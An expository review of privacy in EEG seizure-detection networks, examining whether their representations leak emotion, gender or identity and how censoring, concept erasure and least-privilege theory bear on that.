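If another machine does part of the work, the device can send it a few computed quantities instead of the waveform. In *App Stores for the Brain*, Bonaci, Calo and Chizeck (2014) describe a strict version of this for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), systems that turn brain signals into commands. Two of them filed a patent application in February 2014 for this "BCI Anonymizer", which would run on the user's own device as hardware or trusted software. It would split the raw signal into components and give each application only the ones it needs, much as a phone limits which apps can access its owner's location, and would never store or transmit the raw signal.

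The Anonymizer is a proposed design, and the paper includes no experiment with it. It works only if the signal can be split into wanted and unwanted components, which is hard when seizures and emotions share the same frequency bands and electrodes. In a seizure detector, the strictest version would run the whole network on the device and send only the alarm.

A short list of features can still reveal private information. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) took recordings of 36 people at rest and doing mental arithmetic, and reduced each window to 17 numbers: band powers, ratios between bands and differences between parts of the head. A classifier could tell rest from arithmetic with a balanced accuracy of 78.8%. The same 17 numbers were enough to identify the person's gender 85.8% of the time and which of the 36 people it was 69.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing.

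Gomasta and colleagues did not test emotion, but the network that He and colleagues built takes only band-power shares as input and scored 92.8% on the SEED emotion dataset. Features of this kind can therefore contain at least enough emotional information to reach that score.

Simple repairs helped only a little. In a separate experiment that divided the data differently, adding random noise to all 17 features cut identification from 71.8% to 59.4%, and blanking the eight most revealing features cut it to 51.8%. Accuracy on the arithmetic task barely changed. Gender recognition fell only from 69.1% to 63.3% with noise and to 66.4% with blanking, because different attributes depend on different features. Gender was most visible in theta power and identity in beta power, so a repair aimed at one can miss the other.

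Gomasta and colleagues then trained a small network to transform the features so that they stayed useful for the task but became less useful for recognising private attributes, a form of censoring. Task accuracy was almost unchanged at 78.1%, while gender recognition fell from 85.8% to 56.3% and identification from 69.2% to 20.6%. They measured this with new classifiers trained on the transformed features, so the drop holds for classifiers of that strength. Identification was still about seven times better than guessing.

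Emotion might be harder to remove than gender or identity. Those two stay fixed throughout a recording, so a filter can remove them without altering the changes from one minute to the next. A seizure detector needs those changes, and emotion is one of their causes.

### Filters that hide an attribute without removing it

In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose a method that alters the waveform itself. For each private label, such as male or female, they computed a tiny pattern that a classifier strongly associates with that label. They then added the pattern to every recording with that label. A classifier trained on the altered recordings learns the artificial pattern instead of the real difference, and does badly in testing.

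They tried this on 54 people with three kinds of newly trained network. Accuracy at identifying gender fell from about 80% to 50–51%, which is no better than guessing. The best network's accuracy at identifying people fell from 49% to 10%. Accuracy on the main tasks, such as telling which hand a person was imagining moving, fell by 0.3 points on average.

These figures look better than those for the *NeuroPriv* filter, but the protection is weaker. The altered recordings are almost identical to the originals, so the real differences between men and women remain. An attacker who trains on unaltered recordings of other people would never learn the false pattern. The data processing inequality gives no guarantee either, because the altered signal depends on the label directly as well as through the original recording. Anyone who discovered the patterns could use them to identify the label.

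The method has an even more basic problem when used to hide emotions from others. The device would have to identify the wearer's emotion to add the right pattern to each window, so it would need a built-in emotion recogniser.

Engineers have built filters that aim to remove the emotional tone from speech but keep the words. In *Emotionless*, Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019) break a voice recording down into its pitch, the shape of its spectrum and its noisiness. A network then converts the spectrum of happy or angry speech into that of neutral speech, and a synthesiser rebuilds the voice. The network is a CycleGAN, which learns to convert between two styles without needing the same sentence in both. In a test on about 40 recordings, the filter reduced emotion recognition by about 96%, but a speech recogniser got 35% of the words in the filtered speech wrong.

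Their later version, in *Emotion Filtering at the Edge* (2019), runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The filter reduced emotion recognition by about 91% on 22 test files, but the word error rate rose from 5.3% to 20.7%. In both cases the emotion classifier was trained on unfiltered speech. An attacker who knows about the filter can run emotional speech through it and train a new classifier on the output.

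*Evaluation of Speaker Anonymization on Emotional Speech* (Nourtel, Champion and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference that makes. It measured how well a classifier could still recognise five emotions in speech altered by a voice changer designed to hide who is speaking. A related experiment in *Analyse de l'anonymisation du locuteur sur de la parole émotionnelle* (Nourtel, Champion and colleagues, 2022) used four emotions and added noise to the pitch. The figures are the share of each emotion that the classifier recognised, averaged over the emotions.

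| Filter | Original speech | Filtered, old classifier | Filtered, retrained classifier | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice changer, five emotions | 44.5% | 22.0% | 37.9% | 20% |
| Voice changer with pitch noise, four emotions | 57.1% | 30.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

When tested with the old classifier, both filters seem to remove nearly all the emotion, but the retrained classifier keeps about 70% of its original advantage over guessing. Nourtel and colleagues were not testing a dedicated emotion filter, so we can't conclude from these figures that the one by Aloufi and colleagues fails. But a 91% or 96% reduction measured with an old classifier is very weak evidence that the emotion has gone.

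Speech researchers now expect the harder test when the hidden attribute is the speaker's identity. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition for voice anonymisers, the attacker has the same anonymiser as the user. An EEG filter that is said to hide emotion should be tested against an attacker at least as strong.

Some filters may remove emotional information permanently. Many voice anonymisers reduce speech to an intermediate representation and build the new voice from that. *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* examines a recent anonymiser and concludes that it loses emotion mainly because its intermediate representation contains little of it. If so, by the data processing inequality, no classifier given only the output, even a retrained one, can recover the emotional information that the representation lacks. How much emotion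 is lost remains uncertain, because the 2025 paper measured emotion with a ready-made classifier, and artefacts from the synthesiser biased the results.

### Smaller and narrower networks

Narrowing the network does not prevent someone who has the raw signal from using it to recognise emotions, since they can run any network on it. It matters for people who have the detector's weights or can see its representations.

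The obvious step is to train on seizure recordings alone instead of adapting a general EEG model. Wang and colleagues' small network scored 0.309 on CHB-MIT with 15 channels when they trained it from random weights, and 0.413 when they pre-trained it on general EEG first. Skipping pre-training lowered the score by a quarter, but 0.309 is still above the best rival method's 0.285. A seizure-only detector is therefore a realistic option, though it performs worse than a pre-trained one.

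A compromise would be to pre-train on general EEG but leave out recordings from emotion experiments. This probably achieves little, because INCEPT was pre-trained this way and a linear probe could still predict emotion labels from its representation. Training only to detect seizures at least doesn't reward the network for representing the rest of the signal, though it may still pick up emotional information by accident.

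Making the network smaller does little by itself to prevent emotion recognition. The large NeurDuo has 14 times as many weights as the small one but scored less than two points higher on emotion. The small version's score dropped proportionally more on seizures. He and colleagues' SEED network has only about 842,000 weights, and it still reached 84.1% when they cut its internal width to a quarter. Emotion recognition, at least as these tests measure it, doesn't need a large network. The better reason to prefer a small network is that it can fit on a cheap chip with fixed weights.

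Engineers have two common methods for building a small detector from a large general model. In distillation, they run seizure recordings through the large model and train a small network to reproduce its scores. In pruning, they delete the weights or units in the large model that contribute least to detecting seizures.

The argument for distillation as a form of purpose limitation is clearer. The small network learns about the large one only through its seizure scores, so the data processing inequality limits what it can inherit. Like any seizure network, it may still develop its own features that help with recognising emotions. Engineers often improve the small network by training it to copy the large one's internal representation, but this weakens the protection because that representation may hold emotional information that the scores do not.

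*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studied how to turn broad networks into narrow ones, in experiments with handwritten digits and language models. It found that networks can spread a skill across many components that also serve other skills, in which case pruning can't keep only the wanted skills. A pruned seizure detector might therefore score badly on emotion recognition at first but recover after a little fine-tuning, because pruning left some of the components useful for that task in place.

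The same paper tentatively found that pruning produced better small, narrow models than distillation or training from scratch. If that also holds for EEG, pruning would give the best detector, but it is also the method most likely to leave traces of the general model behind. The finding may not carry over, because a seizure detector is very different from a language model.

Gradient routing is meant to avoid the problem by confining a skill to a part of the network chosen in advance. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. With the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), engineers mark certain examples and let them change only the chosen part. They can later delete that part, which should remove the skill. The paper reports that this can robustly remove capabilities specified beforehand, even when engineers have labelled only some of the relevant data.

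An EEG version might train a general model on many tasks and route everything learned from emotion recordings into one module, which the manufacturer would remove before shipping the detector. That could keep most of the benefit of general pre-training, which a seizure-only network lacks. But routing controls only what the network learns from the marked examples. If the seizure examples teach the rest of the network to measure band power at each electrode, those measurements remain after the emotion module is deleted, and a new emotion head can use them.

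## What a network learns beyond its task, and attempts to remove it

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) introduced the term "overlearning" for when a network trained for one simple task also learns to recognise attributes that the task does not involve. This might happen in a network trained only to detect seizures.

Their best-known example is a network trained to tell men's faces from women's. A probe on its last hidden layer inferred the person's race with 62.18% accuracy, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the photographs, so the probe could infer very little about race from the gender answer alone.

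Song and Shmatikov then trained the gender network on faces of a single race and tested it on faces of four races. The probe still reached between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on which race they used for training. A network can thus separate groups that it never saw together in training. Keeping emotion experiments out of a seizure detector's training data therefore does not guarantee that the detector cannot recognise emotions, as the INCEPT result already suggested.

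Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained for gender with networks trained for the hidden attribute, and found that their lower layers became similar very early in training. This partly explains overlearning, because both tasks seem to need the same general-purpose features. They conjecture that varied training data increases overlearning. A gender network trained on pictures of 500 people's faces moved further from its random starting weights than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. If the conjecture holds for EEG, a detector meant for all patients would overlearn more than one trained on a single wearer.

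Song and Shmatikov compared the probe with guessing, not with a probe on an untrained network. An untrained network's random layers can preserve much of the information in a photograph, so some of the 62% may come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned. A separate test is therefore needed to show whether the trained weights make it easier to learn another task.

### Reading the representation and reusing the network

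Song and Shmatikov tested two attacks. In the first, the attacker trains a probe on their own labelled examples and then applies it to an intercepted representation. The attacker doesn't need the weights, only some way to run the encoder. A company that receives representations from a wristband could collect labelled examples by giving the same wristband to volunteers and showing them film clips.

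In the second attack, someone who has the weights repurposes the network by fine-tuning it with a new head, which they can attach at any layer. Song and Shmatikov did this with labelled datasets 2% to 10% the size of the original, and measured the advantage over training from scratch.

The advantage of repurposing a network over training one from scratch varied widely. A network trained to guess the age of people who wrote tweets gave an advantage of 13.0 points in identifying the author with the smallest dataset and 7.3 points with the largest. A network trained to predict gender gave an advantage of 7 to 15 points in identifying faces, and another gave 0.3 to 4.7 points in predicting race. On health records, where the network predicted a mortality index and the hidden attribute was age, the difference ranged from −1.2 to +0.4 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that repurposed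 networks always beat those trained from scratch.

Each of those health records was a list of 112 yes-or-no facts, which gives a network few general features to learn. Raw EEG is more like an image in this respect, so a seizure detector could plausibly give a larger head start than the health network did.

Song and Shmatikov argue that regulators should control how people apply models instead of what models learn, because nobody can list everything a trained model has learned. This poses a problem for Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal that developers assess a model's possible uses in advance. But a manufacturer that promises only to exclude emotion has an easier job than one that has to list every possible use, because it can at least test for a named attribute.

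### Censoring a network during training

Censoring tries to prevent the leak by changing what the encoder learns. The most common version is adversarial. Engineers add a second classifier, the discriminator D, which tries to predict the sensitive attribute s from the representation z. The encoder E and the task classifier C then train against it:

min over E, C, max over D: average of [γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)], with z = E(x)

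Here x is the input and y is the task label, such as "seizure" or "no seizure". Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to make log p(s | z) as large as possible, so that it predicts the attribute well. It adjusts the encoder's weights to make the same term small while keeping log p(y | z) large, so that the task still works. The number γ sets how much hiding the attribute counts. In practice, engineers train both in small steps and discard the discriminator at the end.

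This method is weak because the encoder only has to get past the discriminator it trains against. It can do so by encoding the attribute in a form that this discriminator doesn't currently detect. A new probe, trained after the encoder is frozen, may find the attribute again.

The information-theoretic version has no opponent. It maximises a single expression made of mutual information terms:

I(z; y) − β I(z; x) − λ I(z; s)

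The first term keeps what the task needs, the second makes the representation forget the input in general, and the third makes it forget the attribute in particular. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so engineers use approximations. For the last term they can use the identity

I(z; s) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | s)

which holds because the representation depends on the attribute only through the input. To make the left side small, the encoder adds random noise to the representation, which limits I(z; x). Meanwhile a decoder learns to rebuild the input from the representation together with the true value of s. Since the decoder gets the attribute for free, the representation can leave it out and still allow a good reconstruction.

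### How much censoring removed

Song and Shmatikov tested both methods on seven datasets. The table below gives accuracies, and its last column shows the network's accuracy on its own task with no censoring, adversarial censoring and information-theoretic censoring, in that order.

| Task and hidden attribute | Guessing | Uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
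| Gender from a face; race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.4 → 90.2 / 88.2 |
| Gender from a face; identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% | 98.8 → 97.9 / 97.7 |
| Indoors or outdoors; type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% | 91.4 → 90.8 / 89.8 |
| Mortality index; age | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% | 84.3 → 80.2 / 82.6 |
| Age from a tweet; author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not tested | 76.2 → 58.0 |
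| Score from a review; author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | not tested | 57.8 → 56.8 |
| Identity from a head; same photo or not | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 77.3 → 52.0 / 29.6 |

Information-theoretic censoring worked best on the scene network, where it reduced the probe's accuracy on the hidden attribute almost to the level of guessing and lowered task performance by 1.6 points. On the network that identified heads, which had the worst result, the same method lowered accuracy by 48 points, yet most of the leaked information could still be recovered. For race, both methods removed a little under half of the probe's advantage over guessing.

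Stronger censoring didn't reliably reduce the leak. With the adversarial method, raising the censoring strength γ worsened task performance on tweets and on one set of faces but hardly changed the leak. On the other set of faces and on the reviews, it made the hidden attribute easier to infer. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the discriminator may overpower the rest of the training.

They also found a way to undo some of the censoring. The attacker first trains an uncensored network to recognise the attribute, then trains a small converter to turn each censored representation into an approximation of what the uncensored network would produce for the same input. Finally, the attacker trains a probe on the converter's output. After adversarial censoring, this raised race inference from 53.3% to 59.4%, restoring most of the original advantage. It worked less well against the information-theoretic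 method, raising scene inference only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

For face identity, the attack on the adversarially censored network reached about 40% after conversion, higher than the 33.7% the plain probe reached without censoring. The converter can't create information about the input, so the plain probe must have missed much of what the representation contained. A low probe score after censoring may also be partly due to a weak probe.

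These figures concern the last hidden layer. Anyone who holds the weights can start from an earlier layer, so Song and Shmatikov also censored one layer at a time in the gender network and measured the head start on face identity. When they censored only the last layer, the layers below still gave a head start of up to about seven points. Lightly censoring the third layer cut the head start to at most 1.5 points and lowered the score on the gender task by 0.6 points. The heaviest censoring of that layer lowered the score by 45 points. Light censoring in the middle of a network therefore looks worth trying on a seizure detector, though someone who fine-tunes for longer or on more data than they did might make up for the smaller head start.

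They conclude that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) object that this conclusion generalises from experiments on a few censoring methods, each aimed at one fixed attribute, and they offer a general proof instead.

### Erasing a concept after training

Censoring requires engineers to retrain the encoder. Concept erasure edits the representations the encoder produces without retraining it. This takes less compute, and the simplest form of erasure comes with a proof.

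Engineers can use LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, to try to erase emotion from a network's representations. It makes the average representation the same for every emotion while changing the representations as little as possible. A linear probe, which only adds up the numbers in a representation with fixed weights, then cannot predict the emotion better than a constant guess. LEACE rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance, removes the directions in which the averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. With k emotions there are at most k − 1 such directions, so erasing the nine states in FACED from a representation of 128 numbers would remove at most eight dimensions.

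The proof covers only linear probes. For example, one of the 128 numbers could be close to 0 when the wearer is calm and close to +1 or −1, equally often, when the wearer is afraid. Its average would be the same in both states, so LEACE would not change it, but a probe that squares the number would separate the two states perfectly.

Methods for removing non-linear traces are newer and less settled. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the problem as still largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods still left non-linear probes 8 to 14 points above chance on three text datasets. Their own method, Obliviator, got to about chance. It minimises a measure of dependence known as HSIC:

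HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K is a table of how similar each pair of the n representations is, L is the same kind of table for the attribute, and H subtracts the averages. Roughly, the measure is larger when inputs with similar representations also tend to share the attribute. With a suitable way of measuring similarity, its true value is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, in which case even a non-linear probe could not predict the attribute from the representation. Engineers can only estimate this value from a finite sample, so a low estimate suggests independence but does not prove it.

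In some cases, complete erasure greatly reduced accuracy on the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) compared methods on short biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession and the concept to erase is gender. With gender inference down to chance, about 56%, profession accuracy was 56% with Obliviator, 61% with Obliviator when it could use the profession labels during erasure, and 74% with the paper's own method. That method trains an encoder and a decoder on the finished representations, so that the new representation has a low HSIC with gender and the decoder can reconstruct the old representation well from the new one plus the gender label. As in information-theoretic censoring, the new representation doesn't have to carry gender because the decoder already has the label.

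An improvement of 13 to 18 points within a year suggests that much of the apparent damage from erasure came from the methods and wasn't inherent in the task. Akbari and colleagues similarly found that erasure did less damage to the representations of more capable language models, which keep gender and profession further apart to begin with. *MANCE* (2026) aims to reduce the damage directly by adding a step to existing methods that keeps the edited representations close to ones the network would naturally produce.

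Simai and colleagues also prove that their approach removes the concept and nothing else, but only under ideal conditions. The reconstruction must be perfect, the independence must hold for the whole population rather than just the sample, and everything worth keeping must be unrelated to the concept. The last condition fails for a patient whose seizures begin with fear, though the paper's simulations suggest that small departures from this condition cause little damage.

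Erasure also protects against fewer people than censoring can. Because it edits the encoder's output, it could protect the wearer from a cloud service that sees only the edited version, but not from someone who has the encoder's weights and can skip the edit.

### Evidence from EEG networks

Most of these results come from faces and text, but EEG networks overlearn too. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, probed an EEG encoder on the emotion-recognition dataset SEED-IV and identified the person 48.1% of the time, where chance is 6.7%.

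Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, tested three foundation models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, on four small datasets covering mental arithmetic, sleep loss, dementia and stress. A person's identity accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the models' representations as it would in random numbers. Fine-tuning the models on the clinical task increased that share in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so engineers can't count on training for a medical purpose to remove irrelevant information.

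Lin and colleagues then used LEACE to erase identity. Before erasure, linear probes identified people 59% to 99.5% of the time; afterwards, their accuracy was at or below chance. A small non-linear probe recovered almost no identity information from LaBraM and CBraMod on most datasets. In REVE, it still identified 56.4% of the people in the sleep dataset, where chance was 2.8%. The same erasure can therefore work well on one encoder and fail on another, and a linear probe would not reveal the difference.

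Erasing identity improved the models' detection of mental arithmetic by 6 to 12 points. Each person was recorded both at rest and doing arithmetic, so information about identity only interfered with the task. The same comparison was impossible for dementia because each person either has the diagnosis or doesn't. The directions that separate people therefore include those that separate the diagnoses, and LEACE removes both.

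Emotion is closer to the first case than the second, since the same wearer has many moods as well as seizures. If moods mostly interfere with seizure detection, removing information about them might do no harm or even reduce false alarms. But mood, unlike identity, changes over time as seizures do, so it may be harder to remove without making detection worse.

The closest test of adversarial censoring on EEG is the NeuroPriv experiment by Gomasta and colleagues, which censored gender, identity and age group. The best new classifier's accuracy on age group fell from 78.9% to 46.7%, where guessing would score 33.3%. In their other experiment, simple noise had made age easier to infer. However, the censored data still revealed something about all three attributes, and Gomasta and colleagues tested it only with three standard classifiers, not with a converter like Song and Shmatikov's. They leave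 emotion to future work.

In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) examined LaBraM's representations of the CHB-MIT seizure recordings, among other tests. A probe could recover information about how the signal's power was spread over frequencies, which emotion recognisers commonly use. Tai also tried several defences on foundation models, including added noise, narrower representations and differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. None substantially reduced the leak while keeping the representations useful. But LaBraM is a general model that its developers never trained to discard anything, so a network trained only on seizures might leak less.

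### What it would take to censor emotion in a seizure detector

The adversarial formula requires recordings labelled for both seizures and emotion. CHB-MIT is labelled only for seizures, and FACED only for emotion. Collecting both labels from the same patients would be difficult, because seizures are rare and many people can't report what they felt during one.

Engineers could instead train one encoder on both datasets, with the seizure classifier learning from CHB-MIT and the discriminator from FACED. But the datasets were recorded with different equipment and from people of different ages, so the encoder could learn to tell them apart and hide emotion only in recordings that resemble FACED. It would then censor emotion very well in tests on FACED but leave it readable in recordings from actual patients.

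A second discriminator, trained to predict which dataset a window came from, could discourage the shortcut. It would have to be given only windows without seizures, because all the seizures come from one dataset and training would otherwise push the encoder to hide them. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing an attribute does more damage when it is unevenly spread across the task labels. Here the imbalance would be extreme, because none of the windows with emotion labels contain seizures. A better solution is to record emotions in people with epilepsy between seizures, on the device they will wear.

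The labels are another difficulty, because a discriminator trained on FACED can do well by recognising the clip instead of the emotion. The encoder would then learn to remove the brain's responses to those 28 films, which may have little to do with its response to a bad meeting. Censoring against many different sources of emotion, such as films, conversations and diary entries, would be safer but would need much more data.

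Song and Shmatikov point out that every known censoring method needs a list of the attributes to hide, with examples of each in the training data. FACED covers nine states, including tenderness, but not stress or boredom, which would probably interest an employer more. Censoring the nine might also weaken stress recognition if stress shares features with them, but the single-race experiment is a reason not to assume that attributes missing from the training data will stay hidden.

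Nobody yet knows how many more seizures a detector would miss if it were censored in this way. Accuracy figures from other tasks are a poor guide because even a tiny change matters in a device that runs all day. If censoring raised the share of windows wrongly flagged from one in a thousand to two, accuracy would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but a detector that sounded an alarm each time would give 43 false alarms a day instead of 22. A fair test would hold the share of detected seizures constant, report the change in false alarms, and look separately at patients whose seizures begin with fear or laughter.

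### The missing experiment

The most direct evidence would come from training a network only to detect seizures, freezing it, and then probing its representation for emotion. A search of machine-learning preprints did not find this experiment, or any that probed a seizure-only network for sex, age or identity. Medical journals may contain such experiments.

In *Adversarial Representation Learning for Robust Patient-Independent Epileptic Seizure Detection*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a detector that splits the EEG into a seizure part and a patient part. They name emotion, along with age and gender, among the patient-related influences they want to separate out. On 14 patients, each tested with a network trained on the other 13, the detector averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues state that the seizure part protects privacy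 because it holds little personal information, but they report no probe that tests this.

The design gives some reason for doubt, because it encourages the patient part to contain identity without discouraging the seizure part from containing it too. A classifier learns to identify the patient from the patient part, but no discriminator examines the seizure part, and nothing in the training objective penalises identity or emotion there. The two parts must add up to the original signal, but both can carry the same information. Although the method is called adversarial, it lacks the term in Song and Shmatikov's formula that penalises a representation for revealing the sensitive attribute.

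Gomasta and colleagues also describe a 2024 headset by Aziz and colleagues that splits a seizure network between the device and a server. Its designers measured privacy by how little the intermediate representation resembled the raw signal, and deeper layers scored better. Gomasta and colleagues point out that a classifier can still infer a private attribute from a representation that looks nothing like the signal. *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) suggests that hospitals would share seizure recordings more readily if nobody could tell which sessions came from the same patient, but it tests its method on brain-computer interface tasks.

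The basic experiment would need only public data. Researchers could train a network on CHB-MIT using the electrodes it shares with FACED, freeze the network, and train a probe on its outputs to classify emotions in FACED recordings, testing the probe on people excluded from its training. They would also need to repeat the probing on an identical network with random weights, because only the difference between the two results would show what seizure training added or removed.

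The result is hard to predict. Band power helps with both tasks, and Lin and colleagues found that medical training strengthened irrelevant information, so the probe may well do better than chance. But seizures are so large compared with the traces of emotion that a network could detect many of them with coarse features. The covariance method in the NeurDuo tests detected seizures fairly well while barely recognising emotions. Seizure training might lower the probe's score below that of the random network, in which case the training itself would do much of the censoring.

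## A proof that useful representations reveal more than the task

Probing one seizure network reveals little about the next one, and a better censoring method may replace one that fails today. Stadler and colleagues wanted a result that covers every encoder, including those nobody has built yet. Their theorem sets a lower limit on what an observer who receives representations, such as a cloud service that runs part of a detector, can learn.

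### What the encoder is supposed to achieve

Stadler and colleagues examine an idea from computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege, under which each program and user has only the access required for the job. Machine-learning researchers later suggested that an encoder could follow the same principle by passing on only the information needed for the task. Stadler and colleagues were the first to define this precisely.

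Let X be a window of signal, Y its label ("seizure" or "no seizure") and Z the representation that the encoder makes from X. An attribute S can be anything connected with the window, such as the wearer's mood, their age or whether they blinked twice. The service guesses S as well as anyone could, first from the label alone and then from the label and the representation together:

leakage about S = log₂ (chance of guessing S from Z and Y ÷ chance of guessing S from Y)

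If the service guesses the mood correctly 50% of the time from the label alone and 60% of the time from the label and representation together, the ratio is 1.2 and the leakage is 0.26 bits.

The comparison starts from the label because detecting seizures means learning whether one occurred. If a patient's seizures cause fear, the label already suggests that the patient is afraid, whatever the encoder does. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage. If the comparison didn't allow for it, the theorem would be close to trivial, because an attribute such as "seizure, except in one particular window" would leak almost as much as the label does.

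An encoder satisfies the principle at level γ if the leakage is at most γ for every attribute. Stadler and colleagues measure the encoder's usefulness with a similar ratio:

utility = log₂ (accuracy on the task from Z ÷ accuracy of always guessing the commoner label)

The theorem also holds if utility is the mutual information between the label and the representation.

The proof requires that every label have a nonzero probability for every window, so that no window completely determines its label. Under that assumption, an encoder with utility above γ cannot satisfy the principle at level γ. So if a representation has a given utility for the task, there is some attribute about which it reveals at least that much beyond what the label reveals.

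### Why the theorem holds

An earlier result in information theory gives the leakage of the worst attribute directly, without a search through all of them. For a service that doesn't know the label, it is

worst leakage = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x)

For each possible representation z, this finds the highest probability with which any window produces z, and then adds up these probabilities. If every window produces the same representation, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. If an encoder without randomness produces n different representations, the sum is n.

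When the service knows the label, the maximum covers only the windows that could have that label, which normally makes the sum smaller. But if no label rules out any window, the maximum covers the same windows as before, and the worst leakage doesn't fall.

The last step applies the data processing inequality, which implies that the representation can't reveal more about the label than it reveals, in the worst case, about the window. So if the worst leakage is at most γ, utility is also at most γ.

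The proof does not need the full assumption. When the label is known, the formula uses the label that gives the largest sum, so it is enough for one label, such as "no seizure", to be possible for every window.

### What the theorem implies when seizures are rare

Suppose half the windows contain seizures and the detector is right 95% of the time. Its utility is log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.93 bits, so there is an attribute that the service becomes at least 1.9 times as likely to guess correctly.

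Seizures are rare in real recordings. If 1% of windows contain them, always answering "no seizure" is right 99% of the time, and even a perfect detector has a utility of only log₂(1/0.99), about 0.015 bits. Measured as mutual information, its utility is at most 0.081 bits. The minimum leakage that the theorem guarantees is therefore close to zero.

However, the proof contains a stronger result than the theorem. Applying the sum to the label instead of the window gives a minimum of

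log₂ (recall + specificity)

where specificity is the share of seizure-free windows that the detector leaves unflagged. This figure doesn't depend on how common seizures are. The table gives the minimum worst-case leakage in bits under each measure.

| Windows with seizures | Recall and specificity | From accuracy | From mutual information | From recall + specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% each | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
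| 1% | 100% each | 0.015 | 0.081 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 95% each | 0 | 0.037 | 0.93 |

About five in six flags in the last row are false, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would ignore them. Accuracy is a poor measure of utility here for the same reason it is a poor score for seizure detectors.

These are all minimums, and actual leakage can be far higher. A single yes-or-no flag leaks at most one bit, but if an encoder without randomness gives each of a million windows a different representation, the worst leakage is about 20 bits, because the service can identify which window it has.

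### The leaking attribute need not be emotion

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that the attribute is a harmful one. The attribute in the proof is close to a serial number for the window. The proof divides each window's probability into equal slices and numbers them, so the service has to guess both the window and an arbitrary slice.

Suppose there are a million equally likely windows, the detector flags half of them, and the neurologist's label contradicts the flag at random in 1% of cases. The service knows the label and receives only the flag. By the formula, there is an attribute that the service would have a one in 50 million chance of guessing correctly without the flag and a one in 25 million chance with it. That doubling counts as one bit of leakage, though it would harm nobody.

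A low worst-case leakage would still have been valuable, because it limits what can leak about any attribute, including emotion. For example, a one-bit flag for a single window can at most double the chance of guessing which of nine equally likely emotions the wearer feels, from 11% to 22%. The theorem shows that a good detector cannot bring this general limit close to zero. It does not settle whether an encoder could hide emotion in particular.

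Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least privilege can't offer better utility than local differential privacy, which seems too strong. Under local differential privacy, the encoder adds enough randomness that no window is more than 2^ε times as likely as another to produce a given representation. They prove that such an encoder satisfies least privilege at level ε, so the same ceiling on utility applies to both, but the two can differ in how close they get to it. With balanced labels, a seizure flag released without added noise can be right 99% of the time with a worst-case leakage of one bit. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 would limit accuracy to two thirds.

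### Faces, and censoring one attribute at a time

The experiments give more reason to worry about ordinary attributes. Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs, and picked 12 attributes that are partly a matter of opinion, such as "smiling" and "attractive". They trained a network to recognise one attribute, then trained a classifier to infer each of the others from the network's last hidden layer. They had set aside a fifth of the photographs, with labels, to train the classifier.

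For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility for the task. For instance, the network trained to recognise smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was white. Leaking a useless serial number could have satisfied the theorem, so the theorem did not guarantee that the leak would appear among a dozen ordinary labels.

They then retrained each network with adversarial censoring aimed at the attribute that had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but another became easier to infer, which Stadler and colleagues call a "whack-a-mole" effect. In every case, at least one attribute still leaked more than the network's utility. They also tried a different censoring method on a network that predicts income from census data, and two of the four attributes tested still leaked more than that network's utility.

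The pattern appeared in earlier layers, in a larger image network and in hospital discharge records. It also held for training updates, which matters if hospitals train a shared detector by exchanging updates instead of recordings.

The censoring results suggest testing a seizure detector for more than emotion, because hiding emotion might make age or identity easier to infer. The manufacturer would have kept a promise about emotion, but the wearer might not be better off overall. The main experiments censored one attribute at a time, so they don't show what would happen if engineers censored several at once.

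### Do seizure labels leave room for doubt?

The theorem applies only if the labels are uncertain, and expert readers of EEG do disagree. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), 30 experts sorted ten-second segments into six classes, including seizure. Two experts agreed 52% of the time on average. Most of the variation came from how much evidence each expert wanted before choosing a class, and little came from differences in skill.

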